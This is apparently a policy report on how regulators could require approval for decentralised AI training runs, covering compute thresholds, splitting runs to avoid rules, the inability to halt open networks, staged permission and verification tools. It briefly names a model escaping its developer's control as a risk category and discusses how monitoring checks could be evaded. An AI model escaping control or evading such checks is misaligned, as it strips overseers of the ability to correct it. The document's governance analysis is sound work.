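The word "structuring" comes from banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, so a customer with $36,000 in cash might try making four deposits of $9,000. A bank must treat several cash deposits as one if it knows they were made by or for the same person on the same day. Splitting up deposits to avoid the report is also a crime, even if the customer earned the money honestly.

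A developer who spreads 1.2 × 10^26 operations over four cloud companies is doing much the same thing, and a similar pair of rules would help. The law could add up all the compute that went into one model and make it an offence to divide a run in order to avoid approval. But motive would be harder to prove than with cash. Few people have a good reason to make four trips to the bank in a day, whereas a developer might use four sites because no single site had enough electricity.

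The comparison works less well for an open network. Banking law adds up transactions made for the same person, but the 60 contributors above are separate people, and none of them has split anything. Only a rule that adds up compute by model would cover them. Banks also know how much cash they have received, whereas a cloud company knows how many chips a customer has rented but often can't tell whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions.

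Adding up compute by model therefore solves the legal problem, but someone still has to detect runs that are split between providers. Kryś and colleagues think cloud companies might detect a split run from the volume of data each group of chips exchanges and the internet addresses it communicates with. They expect this to be difficult unless the companies share information, and say work on customer checks and workload monitoring is progressing too slowly. American banks already have legal protection when they share information about suspected money laundering with each other. Cloud companies could get similar protection for the kind of data-sharing scheme Transformer describes. The scheme would give competitors and the government a fairly detailed picture of who was training what, so the law would need to limit how they used that information. It would also miss contributors who own their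 machines.

Registering hardware would cover some of those owners. MIRI's draft treaty would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be registered. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, estimates that a developer could exceed existing and proposed compute thresholds, at extra cost, using clusters too small to fall under any proposed registration rule. The estimate comes from a simulation based on published results from smaller runs, not a demonstration, but it suggests that a register based on computing speed alone would be incomplete.

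Rahman's main recommendation is to register clusters by memory as well as speed. A site that must hold a full copy of the model can only help train a model that fits in its memory. A test that could be met by either measure would be harder to avoid than one based on speed alone, but it would also cover more owners who have nothing to do with frontier training.

The treaty's speed threshold is already low. Going by Nvidia's advertised speeds, the eight B200s that each Covenant-72B contributor needed are equivalent to about 18 H100s, so their owners would have had to register. The gaming cards used in Pluralis-8B would have been well below the threshold.

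### Revenue and spending

Lawmakers usually combine a compute threshold with a financial test, so that the heaviest duties fall on companies that can afford them. Utah's HB 286, which failed in the state senate this year, applied its main duties only to developers that trained models using more than 10^26 operations and earned at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The June version of the Obernolte–Trahan proposal also included a revenue test, set at more than $500 million, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

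The July bill changed the test so that a frontier developer is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A "very large" one had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. For very large developers, a licensed outside body also assesses whether the framework is adequate.

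This is an improvement for centralised companies, because an AI company may spend billions on training long before it earns much. However, some revenue is still required, so a heavily funded laboratory that had not yet sold anything would not face the larger duties.

Financial tests fit decentralised training badly. The bill adds up compute by model, but like the state laws, it counts only the money spent by a developer and its affiliates, so it would miss most of a consortium's spending. Suppose ten independent organisations each spend $150 million on a shared model, coordinated by a small foundation. The model costs $1.5 billion, but no member reaches the $1 billion limit and the foundation spends almost nothing. If the run passes 10^26 operations, the foundation is a frontier developer but not a large one.

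Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, measures cost in a way that would work better. The bill, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require operators to be able to shut down certain systems. It covers a system only if the computing for its training would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, so it doesn't matter who paid or whether the contributors used their own machines. At the hourly price and chip speed that Sastry and colleagues assumed in 2024, the 60 contributors' run would cost about $156 million and exceed this threshold. But according to Broadband Breakfast, the operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, so the bill would not cover a model that a network gives away.

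A threshold based on market prices also changes over time without any action by lawmakers. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so the threshold rises. That keeps small developers outside the rule, but it is the wrong direction if the rule is meant to catch a fixed level of danger.

### Tested capability

A rule could instead apply to any model that does something dangerous in tests. It then wouldn't matter how many machines the 60 contributors used or how efficient the run was. The finished model would need approval if it could help someone make a biological weapon, but not if it performed like a mediocre model from three years ago.

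A draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, and the department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

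That is a power to stop a model after someone has found a problem, so it is not an approval rule. It also assumes there is a laboratory for the evaluators to visit. If an open network leaves a complete copy of the weights on every contributor's machine, anyone can test the model, but dozens of people would already have a copy by the time a judge issued an order.

If permission is needed *before* training, the regulator has to predict what a model will be able to do from tests of earlier or smaller models, and the prediction can be wrong. GPT-3's early versions could barely do arithmetic, but the ability seemed to appear quite suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for nearly correct answers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* responds that practical uses often require exact answers, so the jumps may still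 surprise regulators.

The type of training data can be a rough proxy for a particular ability. President Biden's executive order, in effect until January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A decentralised run the size of Covenant-72B would have exceeded the lower threshold if it had trained on genomes, and a regulator could have known that before the run began. This seems a good model for an approval rule, although it works only for dangers that come from an identifiable kind of data.

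### Has the technology overtaken thresholds?

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds were a reasonable way to identify the models that the four largest companies would train over the next couple of years, but would not last. As computing gets cheaper, he argued, a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies. Raising the threshold spares them, but developers are also learning to do more with less compute, so models below the new threshold soon have the abilities that worried lawmakers. As an example, Ball said that some models with only 8 billion weights matched GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after its release.

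He adds that reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, do better when they spend more time on a question. That computing happens after training, so it doesn't count towards a training threshold. Ball thought that two versions of o1 would probably have fallen outside SB 1047, a bill written to cover the next generation of frontier models. The last problem he raises is that if cloud companies must identify only customers above a certain amount of compute, anyone who wants to stay anonymous will know how small to make each part of a decentralised training run.

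The point about cloud customers is right, but it is an argument against applying the threshold to each supplier separately. Adding up a customer's use across suppliers, as in the bank example, would remove most of the advantage of splitting it. Decentralised training also usually needs more compute than centralised training to produce a model of the same quality, although that compute is harder to see. Kryś and colleagues emphasise that low-communication methods change how developers can use chips, but that developers with the most chips keep their lead.

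Newer definitions also partly address the objection about reasoning models. The EU's guidelines and the FRONTIER Act both count reinforcement learning, which is how developers train models to reason. Neither counts the computing a model does when it answers a question, so a developer can still improve results by increasing that computing without adding to the total.

The dilemma about raising or lowering the threshold is harder to resolve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accepts that compute is an imperfect measure of danger, and treats a threshold as a first filter that leads to closer examination and can be updated. This works well where crossing the threshold triggers reporting or testing, because a mistake means some paperwork for the developer. It works less well for an approval rule, since a harmless project above the threshold would have to wait for permission and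 a dangerous one below it would need none. The EU's arrangement handles both errors better than a threshold alone would, because providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate smaller models.

Regulators need to be able to both raise and lower thresholds. The Commission can adjust the EU's threshold. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department review its thresholds at least every two years, but would only let it raise them. That would protect small companies from the first half of Ball's dilemma but wouldn't address the second.

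Lowering the threshold to keep pace with better algorithms would eventually catch very small models. The law journal article cites research finding that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute about every nine months. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to the size of Covenant-72B's run in just under six years. It would then also catch one of the Commission's examples, a language model with only a billion weights whose training took 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

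## At what stage should permission be required?

A threshold determines which training runs need permission, but not when the developer has to ask for it. Evidence about a model builds up as training goes on, while the regulator's power to prevent harm usually shrinks. A company training on its own chips can manage this conflict by keeping the finished model on its servers for weeks while people test it. In an open network, contributors may have the model before anyone has tested it.

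| Point of decision | Evidence by then | Who could stop one firm's run or model | Who could stop an open network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Plans, security arrangements, tests of earlier or smaller models | The firm | The organisers, who have not yet recruited anyone |
| At set amounts of compute | Tests of a part-trained model | The firm | The organisers, if the run needs their machines; otherwise each contributor separately |
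| Before release | Tests of the finished model | The firm | Nobody, if contributors hold full copies |
| Hosting and use | Incidents and real misuse | The firm, by cutting off access | Each hosting company, but only for its own users |

### What the regulator would know

Before training starts, a regulator has to rely on forecasts of what the model will be able to do. Developers fit formulas called scaling laws to past models and use them to predict a new model's average error from its compute and training data. They can convert the predicted error into rough estimates of its test scores. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, relies on such forecasts but concedes that they may miss abilities that appear suddenly.

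Forecasts are even less reliable for decentralised training, because nobody knows in advance how much compute will be wasted as the copies drift apart. The earlier example of a 60-contributor run using 3 × 10^25 operations could be equivalent to a centralised run of about 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 operations, based on the efficiencies that Epoch AI's figures imply for very large and very small networks.

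Evidence about security and control is much better at this stage. A regulator can find out who will hold the weights, how well they will protect them, and whether anyone will be able to pause the run. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) ("Anthropic postpones pre-training of its next AI model by more than six weeks; CEO proposes five principles for regulation"), Anthropic moved the start of pre-training from November to January to protect the weights better and improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. The company had no new model to test, but it could judge whether its precautions were good enough.

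During training, developers save intermediate copies of the model, called checkpoints, which they can test. An open network may make this testing easier for a regulator than a company would. Anyone with eight B200 chips could register for Covenant-72B, and every contributor's machine updated the whole model after each round. A government agency could have joined and tested each version without asking anyone.

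Checkpoint tests can still underestimate the final model. Covenant-72B's MMLU score, for example, jumped near the end of training, when the team changed the data. Salvador would reduce this problem by having developers briefly fine-tune each checkpoint before testing it, to bring out abilities that the raw model doesn't show.

Reviews also take time. The 60 contributors would reach 10^25 operations on day 33 of their 100-day run. If the regulator then took 30 days to decide and training continued, the run would use another 9 × 10^24 operations, nearly doubling the total. If training stopped instead, the chips would sit idle for a month and some volunteers might not come back.

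The evidence is much better once the model is finished, because testers can repeat the developer's experiments and try to get around the model's safeguards. After public release, the regulator also learns about misuse that no tester thought of, but by then someone may already have been hurt.

### The no-off problem

The no-off problem is that no single party can halt training in a fully open network, and contributors may already hold the weights by the time a regulator decides training should stop.

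It might be possible in practice to halt a training run that nobody formally controls. Covenant-72B had no central server to switch off, because its contributors combined the updates on their own machines. But they relied on a validator to choose which updates counted, and on payments that made taking part worthwhile. Whoever controlled the validator and the payments could probably have greatly slowed the run.

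Getting the weights back would be much harder. Each Covenant-72B machine went through about 186,000 batches at 30 batches a round, or about 6,200 rounds. After each round, every active contributor had a complete and slightly different version of the model. Suppose the 60 contributors train in the same way, a regulator orders them to stop halfway, and 20 carry on from their own copies. At a third of the original speed, they would finish the remaining 1.5 × 10^25 operations in 150 days instead of 50.

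For a network like this, approval before release comes too late, because contributors have been receiving the model since the first round. The regulator has to decide before training, or at a compute level where a part-trained model is still fairly harmless. If the abilities that worry the regulator tend to appear at around 10^25 operations, for example, it might require a decision at 3 × 10^24. But it would then be relying on the forecasts just described, or on tests of a model that doesn't yet have those abilities.

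The network's design can change this. In Pluralis-8B, no contributor held the first or last of the model's seven stages, so contributors could not have assembled a complete model from their parts. A review before release could have worked there, because Pluralis had the only full copy. A regulator could therefore permit a run on condition that no contributor ever receives all the weights, and could check this in the software before training starts. The protection would be imperfect, since contributors who pooled the five middle stages could presumably train replacements for the two missing ones at a fraction of the original cost.

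A consortium has a milder version of the same problem. If each university and hospital trains a full copy of the model, about ten organisations hold the weights from the start. The foundation knows who they are and can sue a member that publishes its copy, but it can't prove that a member has deleted its copy when told to.

### Barnett's case for deciding before training

Barnett, who works at MIRI, thinks governments have to act before training even when a single company is responsible. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but just a few chips can then run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which anyone with a 100 Mbps connection could download in about 22 hours.

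Barnett argues that a government can't reverse a decision to allow such a model. Ordinary training produces many copies, because developers run the model on many chips at once and save checkpoints along the way. Even if the developer deleted them all, it might be impossible to prove this to another country. Tamper-proof logs wouldn't be enough, because someone might have extracted the weights by measuring physical traces such as a chip's power use, which is easier for the developer than for an outsider. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A government that couldn't be sure the model was gone would have to monitor every cluster capable of running it, including very small ones.

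The points about copying are convincing, but the conclusion depends on how dangerous the model is. Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could directly cause catastrophic harm, substantially help develop another model that could, or be modified to do either. This category is very broad, and he accepts that nobody can yet measure when a model has entered it. He therefore recommends acting early, which in practice means stopping runs on the basis of forecasts. The regime he describes prohibits training above a compute limit instead of reviewing applications. He acknowledges that his measures are less useful to governments that would accept considerably less certainty.

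How much damage one stolen copy could do also matters. Barnett notes that a model that needed a lot of computing to give dangerous results might only be able to do so on large clusters that governments already monitored. A copy on one server might be enough to help someone make a pathogen, but it could not run thousands of hacking attempts at once. His argument is therefore stronger for biological weapons than for large-scale cyberattacks.

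Decentralised training weakens one of Barnett's premises, because training is a good point of control mainly while it needs many chips that governments can watch. He lists distributed training among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. Even so, a network of 300 machines exchanging data for weeks is probably easier to find than one server running a downloaded model. His conclusion seems right for open networks that give every contributor the weights, whether or not it is right for companies.

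### The case for waiting until release

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for review at release in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares frontier models to aircraft. Under his proposal, developers would have to put models through technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse a release that failed to meet high safety standards. He says that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so legislation then would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the most serious dangers. A regulator trying to judge a particular model before it exists could face much the same problem.

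Salvador also thinks a new system might begin by requiring approval only before release, and add approval before training once models become more attractive to thieves. Starting this way would let the regulator learn from real models before it had to make forecasts.

The aircraft comparison works well for models that users reach through a company's servers. In January 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft until they passed inspections, and a government could similarly tell a company to take a model offline. Unlike an aircraft, though, a model's weights can be copied, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep using and sharing them. Review at release would also miss powerful models that a company used only internally, for instance to help build the next one.

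Review at release is a reasonable main check when one organisation holds the weights and protects them well. It would do little about a model like Covenant-72B, whose contributors didn't need a release to get the weights.

### Permission in stages

The regulator doesn't have to choose a single point. Under Salvador's scheme, which draws mainly on how the FAA certifies aircraft designs, a developer would pass through five phases and need official approval to move between them:

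1. **Ideation.** The developer reports how much compute it plans to use. Below 10^26 operations, it usually has nothing further to do.
2. **Before training.** The developer submits the model's design, its data, a schedule, its safety measures, the data centres it will use, and a forecast of the model's abilities at each checkpoint. The regulator verifies these and authorises training.
3. **Training.** The developer tests the checkpoints against its forecasts while the regulator monitors the run. Together they draw up the requirements that the finished model must meet.
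4. **Compliance.** The developer runs the agreed tests, and the regulator repeats a sample of them with full access to the model. If satisfied, it approves specific uses.
5. **After deployment.** The developer reports incidents and keeps testing the model. The regulator inspects its sites and can suspend the approval.

If a checkpoint performs much better than forecast, the developer has to revise its forecasts and may need stronger security. The regulator can order a pause in an extreme case, such as when a model matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is still improving quickly. Developers have a reason to forecast honestly, since forecasting too high means paying for unnecessary security and forecasting too low risks a pause.

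Drug trials follow a similar pattern. The FDA reviews an application to begin human trials within 30 days, and the company uses the results of each phase to design the next. Before the first trial, the company needs to show a good enough case for giving the drug to a few people, but doesn't need to prove that it works. Drug trials take years, whereas frontier models usually train for several months, so Salvador proposes that the developer and regulator plan the final tests during training.

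A drug's sponsor can stop supplying a hospital that breaks the trial's rules, but a contributor to an open network may already have everything it needs to continue training. The first permission therefore matters more than it does in a drug trial.

Salvador's scheme would be very hard to apply to an open-network run. The authorisation names the data centres where training may happen, but machines joined and left the Pluralis-8B run hundreds of times. A home gaming computer would not pass a security check designed to stop well-funded thieves. A volunteer network also can't guarantee a schedule, and Covenant AI had to change its training plan when fewer people joined than expected. Applied literally, the scheme would effectively ban open-network runs above 10^26 operations.

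Requiring approval in stages might work for networks with a gatekeeper. Machines could stay in Pluralis's run only if the company kept renewing their credentials. A regulator could require the organiser of such a run to stop renewing credentials at a set amount of compute until the regulator had approved the next stage. The run would stop by default, and nobody would have to persuade hundreds of contributors to leave. This would not be guaranteed in a network that let contributors ignore the credential.

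### Approving now and testing later

Regulators sometimes approve a product before the evidence is complete, on condition that its maker does more research afterwards. They may be tempted to do the same for AI, since developers are in a hurry and there is no agreement on which tests are good enough. The record with drugs is discouraging. Five years after the FDA's 2008 drug approvals, the makers had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 follow-up commitments. Some of the other 59 may have been late rather than abandoned, but doctors were prescribing the drugs in the meantime.

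These companies were easy to find, wanted future approvals, and were selling products the FDA could take off the market. An open network might have only a small foundation that closes after the run, and its contributors may never apply for approval again. Once they have the weights, the regulator can no longer withhold an approval they need.

It would be better to make the developer meet each condition before it can use more compute. For example, the regulator could let the 60 contributors use 3 × 10^24 operations, then 10^25, then the full 3 × 10^25. If they hadn't finished the promised safety tests by the second limit, they couldn't use the remaining two-thirds of the compute. This would work well for a run that stops by default. In a network like Covenant-72B's, though, contributors who ignored the limit could continue, and even those who obeyed would keep a model trained with 10^25 operations.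 The regulator would need to account for this when setting the first limit, and leave little of the important testing until after it.

### Access before release in the United States

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, applies shortly before release. According to the Federal Register, the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones are "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that one earlier draft had a 90-day window and another would have made vetting mandatory. *Free to Build* (2026), a commentary in the newsletter aicentral, describes the same pattern in the June draft of the Obernolte–Trahan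 bill, which would have barred states for three years from regulating model development but let them regulate how people use AI.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days isn't long enough to find the risks. It also mentions that the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Earlier agreements had given government testers access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, but these covered only some developers and didn't require the testers to publish anything.

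American practice therefore depends heavily on how officials treat each company, and outsiders have found it hard to check how the system works. In mid-October, the administration still hadn't published its framework, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said it remained unclear, among other things, which models the framework covered.

This approach would not work for an open-network run. Anthropic could suspend access because users had to go through Anthropic to use the model. In an open network, there might be nobody to give the government early access, and a 30-day head start would be useless if contributors already had the weights. Officials could ask hosting companies to remove the model, which would stop most casual users but not people running it on their own machines.

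The congressional proposals have similar limits. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could use this power during training, so it might reach a startup coordinating an open network, but contributors who had the weights and software could carry on without the startup. A company that hosts its own model could meet the AI Kill Switch Act's shutdown requirement fairly easily by cutting off its users, but this would not work for a network that gives its weights to everyone.

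### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June alongside Amodei's essay, proposes giving governments the legal power to prevent or discourage the *deployment* of models that could well cause a catastrophe. Developers would have to test their models, use independent evaluators and protect the weights. Those that broke the rules would face fines linked to their worldwide revenue.

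The framework covers only models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that compute. Even a much larger open-network run would probably be exempt, because its coordinator would be too small and its contributors' spending would be spread across many people. The framework would therefore reach the companies most able to comply. That is sensible for models sold by large firms, but it would miss the runs that are hardest to stop at release.

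By the end of November, Amodei wanted governments to be able to act earlier. Mynavi News describes five principles he proposed for legislation covering companies at or near the frontier. The companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit the models. Authorities could use a defined procedure to halt release, internal use or training if the risk to society was unacceptable, and could block training if a model passed a certain level of ability without adequate safety and security measures. These two powers would go well beyond the June framework, but officials would still have to step in to stop a run, whereas under an approval rule no run could start without their permission.

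Another principle would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and would let the regulator extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version itself. The wait gives researchers time to study the model, but it works only if no one outside the company has access. If an open network's contributors held the weights, any of them could start using the model for AI research on the day it finished training.

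Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some lawmakers and safety experts thought the proposal too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, responded by promoting his bill with Senator Bernie Sanders. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

A power to block training comes closest, among the measures proposed in 2026, to what a regulator would need for an open network. But Amodei's version applies to frontier companies, so it would not cover a network whose members each do a small part of the work. It could cover such a network if legislators applied it to any run above a compute threshold, whoever owned the chips. The regulator would also have to use the power before contributors received a model worth keeping.

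## How could a regulator check compliance, at home and abroad?

A condition such as "pause at 10^25 operations" means little if the regulator can get the figure only from the developer, which is roughly the position today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU's AI Act, President Biden's former executive order and Britain's voluntary testing scheme all rely on what developers report, and that none of these governments has an independent technical way to check the compute figures. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a more deliberate version of this reliance on developers in California's SB 53, under which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies can then verify their claims.

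That approach can work for a company that has come forward. An approval rule also has to catch people who should have applied and didn't, so the regulator needs evidence from somebody else. The table compares eight possible sources. Its readiness ratings follow *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* where that paper gives them.

| Tool | Readiness in 2026 | One firm, many sites | Consortium | Open network | Run split to avoid the rules |
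|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks by clouds | Partly in use | Covers rented chips | Covers the cloud members | Covers only rented machines | Useful if clouds pool records |
| Workload classification | Usable with cooperative customers | Useful | Covers the cloud members | Little use | Less accurate |
| Chip register | Possible soon | Useful | Useful | Misses gaming cards | Identifies the clouds, not the customer |
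| Location checks | Demonstrated | Useful | Useful | Data-centre chips only | Little use |
| Licences built into chips | Years away | Strong in principle | Strong in principle | Only chips that have them | Strong if the licence counts total use |
| Inspections | Ready | Useful | Useful, with each state's consent | Impractical | Useful once there is a suspect |
| Financial records | Ready | Useful | Useful | Can trace payments, not volunteers | May link the parts |
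| Whistleblowing | Legal protection incomplete | Useful | Useful | Depends on contributors knowing the rule | Often the best chance |

### Records that cloud companies hold

A cloud company can check customers much as a bank does, by asking who they are, who ultimately owns them and what they want the chips for. It already records how many chip-hours each customer uses, and on which chips, for billing and fraud detection. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

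Pooling the clouds' records would bring the warning forward. The split run uses 3 × 10^25 operations at each of four clouds over 100 days. If the warning came at 25% of New York's threshold of 10^26 operations, each cloud would issue its own on day 83. With pooled records, the total would pass that mark on day 21, though the warning would come then only if someone recognised the four customers as one.

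Chip-hours don't show what the chips are doing. Classification software tries to infer this without access to the customer's code, using signs such as power draw, network traffic and memory use. In one set of tests, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But most large jobs are not training runs, so many of the jobs it flagged in practice would be false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 jobs were training, and the software misclassified 5% of the training jobs and 5% of the others, it would flag about 95 jobs and be wrong about half of them. Its flags would still be a good way to decide whom to question, but they would be weak evidence for stopping a run.

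*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that the software is less accurate when a run is spread across providers, and that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to mislead it. The software may also work poorly for reinforcement learning, where generating attempts at problems looks much like answering users' questions.

### Registers, location checks and licences

A chip register would give each advanced chip an identifying number and log every sale or transfer until the chip is destroyed. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start one. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Auditors would check random entries. If 1% of a company's chips had gone missing, an auditor who looked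 for 300 chips picked at random from its entries would have about a 95% chance of finding that at least one was missing.

A register only helps a regulator track the chips it covers, and many chips are already unaccounted for. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each matched an H100, they would be enough for about 11 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10^26 operations each.

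Location checks could show whether a registered chip is where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the whole exchange takes t milliseconds, then:

distance from server ≤ 300 × t / 2 kilometres

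A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Servers in several places can narrow down the area. Researchers have estimated that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules that Congress was considering "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to an interview relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

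The Chip Security Act may soon pass. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that in early December the last of the lawmakers whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March version that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips. The department could choose location checks, on-site audits or other methods.

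The act would be of limited help in enforcing an approval rule. The passage that Rehman quotes covers chips exported from the United States or moved within a foreign country, so it would not help a regulator trace servers inside the United States. The act is also aimed at smuggling, and CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses location checks for that purpose. A chip can be in its authorised location and still be used for an unapproved training run.

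A licence built into the chip would control its use as well as its location. The chip would need a new digital certificate at regular intervals to keep working normally. In one design described by the research organisation RAND, a chip without a valid certificate would fall to 1% of its normal performance. A regulator could then limit a run by declining to renew certificates, without having to find and persuade every contributor. A related device would count the operations a chip performed and sign the total, which would make it much easier to add up the compute of 60 contributors. H100s already have counters of this kind, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to prove compute use to a regulator.

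Both devices need more research. One estimate is that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to enter use. If work began now, they would be in place between 2032 and 2035. The devices also face political resistance. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, stresses that the bill must not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that restricts where a chip works.

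### Inspectors, money and insiders

Inspections need no new technology. An inspector can count the chips in a building, compare them with the register, and ask staff what they are running. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. At that rate, a company training at five data centres would need 10 inspectors and a consortium with 10 sites would need 20. An open network of 300 machines would need 600, and the regulator would need the legal power to enter people's homes. Inspections also show only what is happening on the day. Rehman complains that the Chip Security Act refers to "periodic" audits, because random or short-notice visits are much more useful.

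Financial records are useful because banks, suppliers and electricity companies create them for their own reasons. At the prices used earlier, each of the four parts of the split run would cost about $156 million, and the payments could show that four apparently separate projects have the same backer. In a consortium, the contracts, grants and invoices would show which members supplied chips.

An open network's payments may be easier to trace than a private company's because a public blockchain records them. The records show accounts rather than names, but exchanges that convert tokens into ordinary money often have to identify their customers, so an investigator may be able to find out who owns an account. Unpaid contributors leave no payments to trace, and Barnett warns that smuggled chips may not appear in financial or sales records at all.

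The engineers on a split run would probably know that the four parts belonged together, even if none of the cloud companies did. The US Senate has passed a bill to encourage people to report chip export violations, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). It would give them confidentiality, financial awards and protection from retaliation, according to Rocco in *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. An approval rule would need a similar law for training runs, which should protect volunteers and contractors as well as employees, since an open network may not employ anyone.

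### What an open network records about itself

A decentralised run produces a good deal of evidence as it operates, because participants who don't trust one another need a way to check who has done what. The public ledger for Covenant-72B recorded which accounts had registered. The project also published the model's size, the amount of training text, the number of training rounds and the average number of contributors.

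A regulator could test whether such figures fit together. Covenant-72B's 6,200 or so rounds used an average of 16.9 updates each, which makes about 105,000 updates. Dividing the estimated total of 4.8 × 10^23 operations by that number gives:

(4.8 × 10^23) / 105,000 ≈ 4.6 × 10^18 operations per update

A contributor's eight chips, equivalent to about 18 H100s, could have performed about 2.1 × 10^19 operations in the 20 minutes allowed for each round. The published figures therefore imply that the machines ran at a little over a fifth of their advertised speed, which is plausible. A result of 150% would have meant that something was wrong. But every figure came from the same project, so their agreement shows that the account is consistent without proving it true.

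Proofs of the work done can provide stronger evidence. In a method called proof-of-learning, the trainer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data came next. A checker later starts from one saved copy, repeats that stretch of training and checks whether the result roughly matches the next copy. The match won't be exact, because different chips round numbers slightly differently.

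Suppose an open network had kept everything needed to repeat each of its 105,000 updates. Repeating 100 of them, chosen at random, would take one eight-chip server about 33 hours. If 5% of the updates were false, the check would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of finding at least one. If 1% were false, the chance would be 63%. The check would take little compute compared with the original run, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classes proofs of training as a research problem, because nobody has a version that is both efficient and provably secure. The proofs that Kryś and colleagues describe in peer-to-peer networks are meant only to show other participants that a newcomer did its share, and they don't show a regulator that the run was safe or lawful.

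Published checkpoints are the most useful of these records because the regulator can download them and test their capabilities itself. Repeating some of the training would help to confirm that a checkpoint came from the declared run.

A regulator could reasonably accept these records as evidence that a run exists and has reached at least a certain size. People rarely invent a public record showing that they have broken a rule, although a project selling tokens might exaggerate its scale. They are poor evidence that a run has stayed below a limit, because a ledger contains only what participants put into it. The records also can't show who owns an account, where the machines are, or whether someone has copied the model and continued training it elsewhere.

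### Checking data without collecting it

Published summaries of training data are the easiest data check to introduce, because EU law already requires them from providers of general-purpose models. A regulator can use a summary to decide what sort of material to ask about. But the provider writes it, and in a consortium the foundation would rely on the hospitals' descriptions of records it had never seen.

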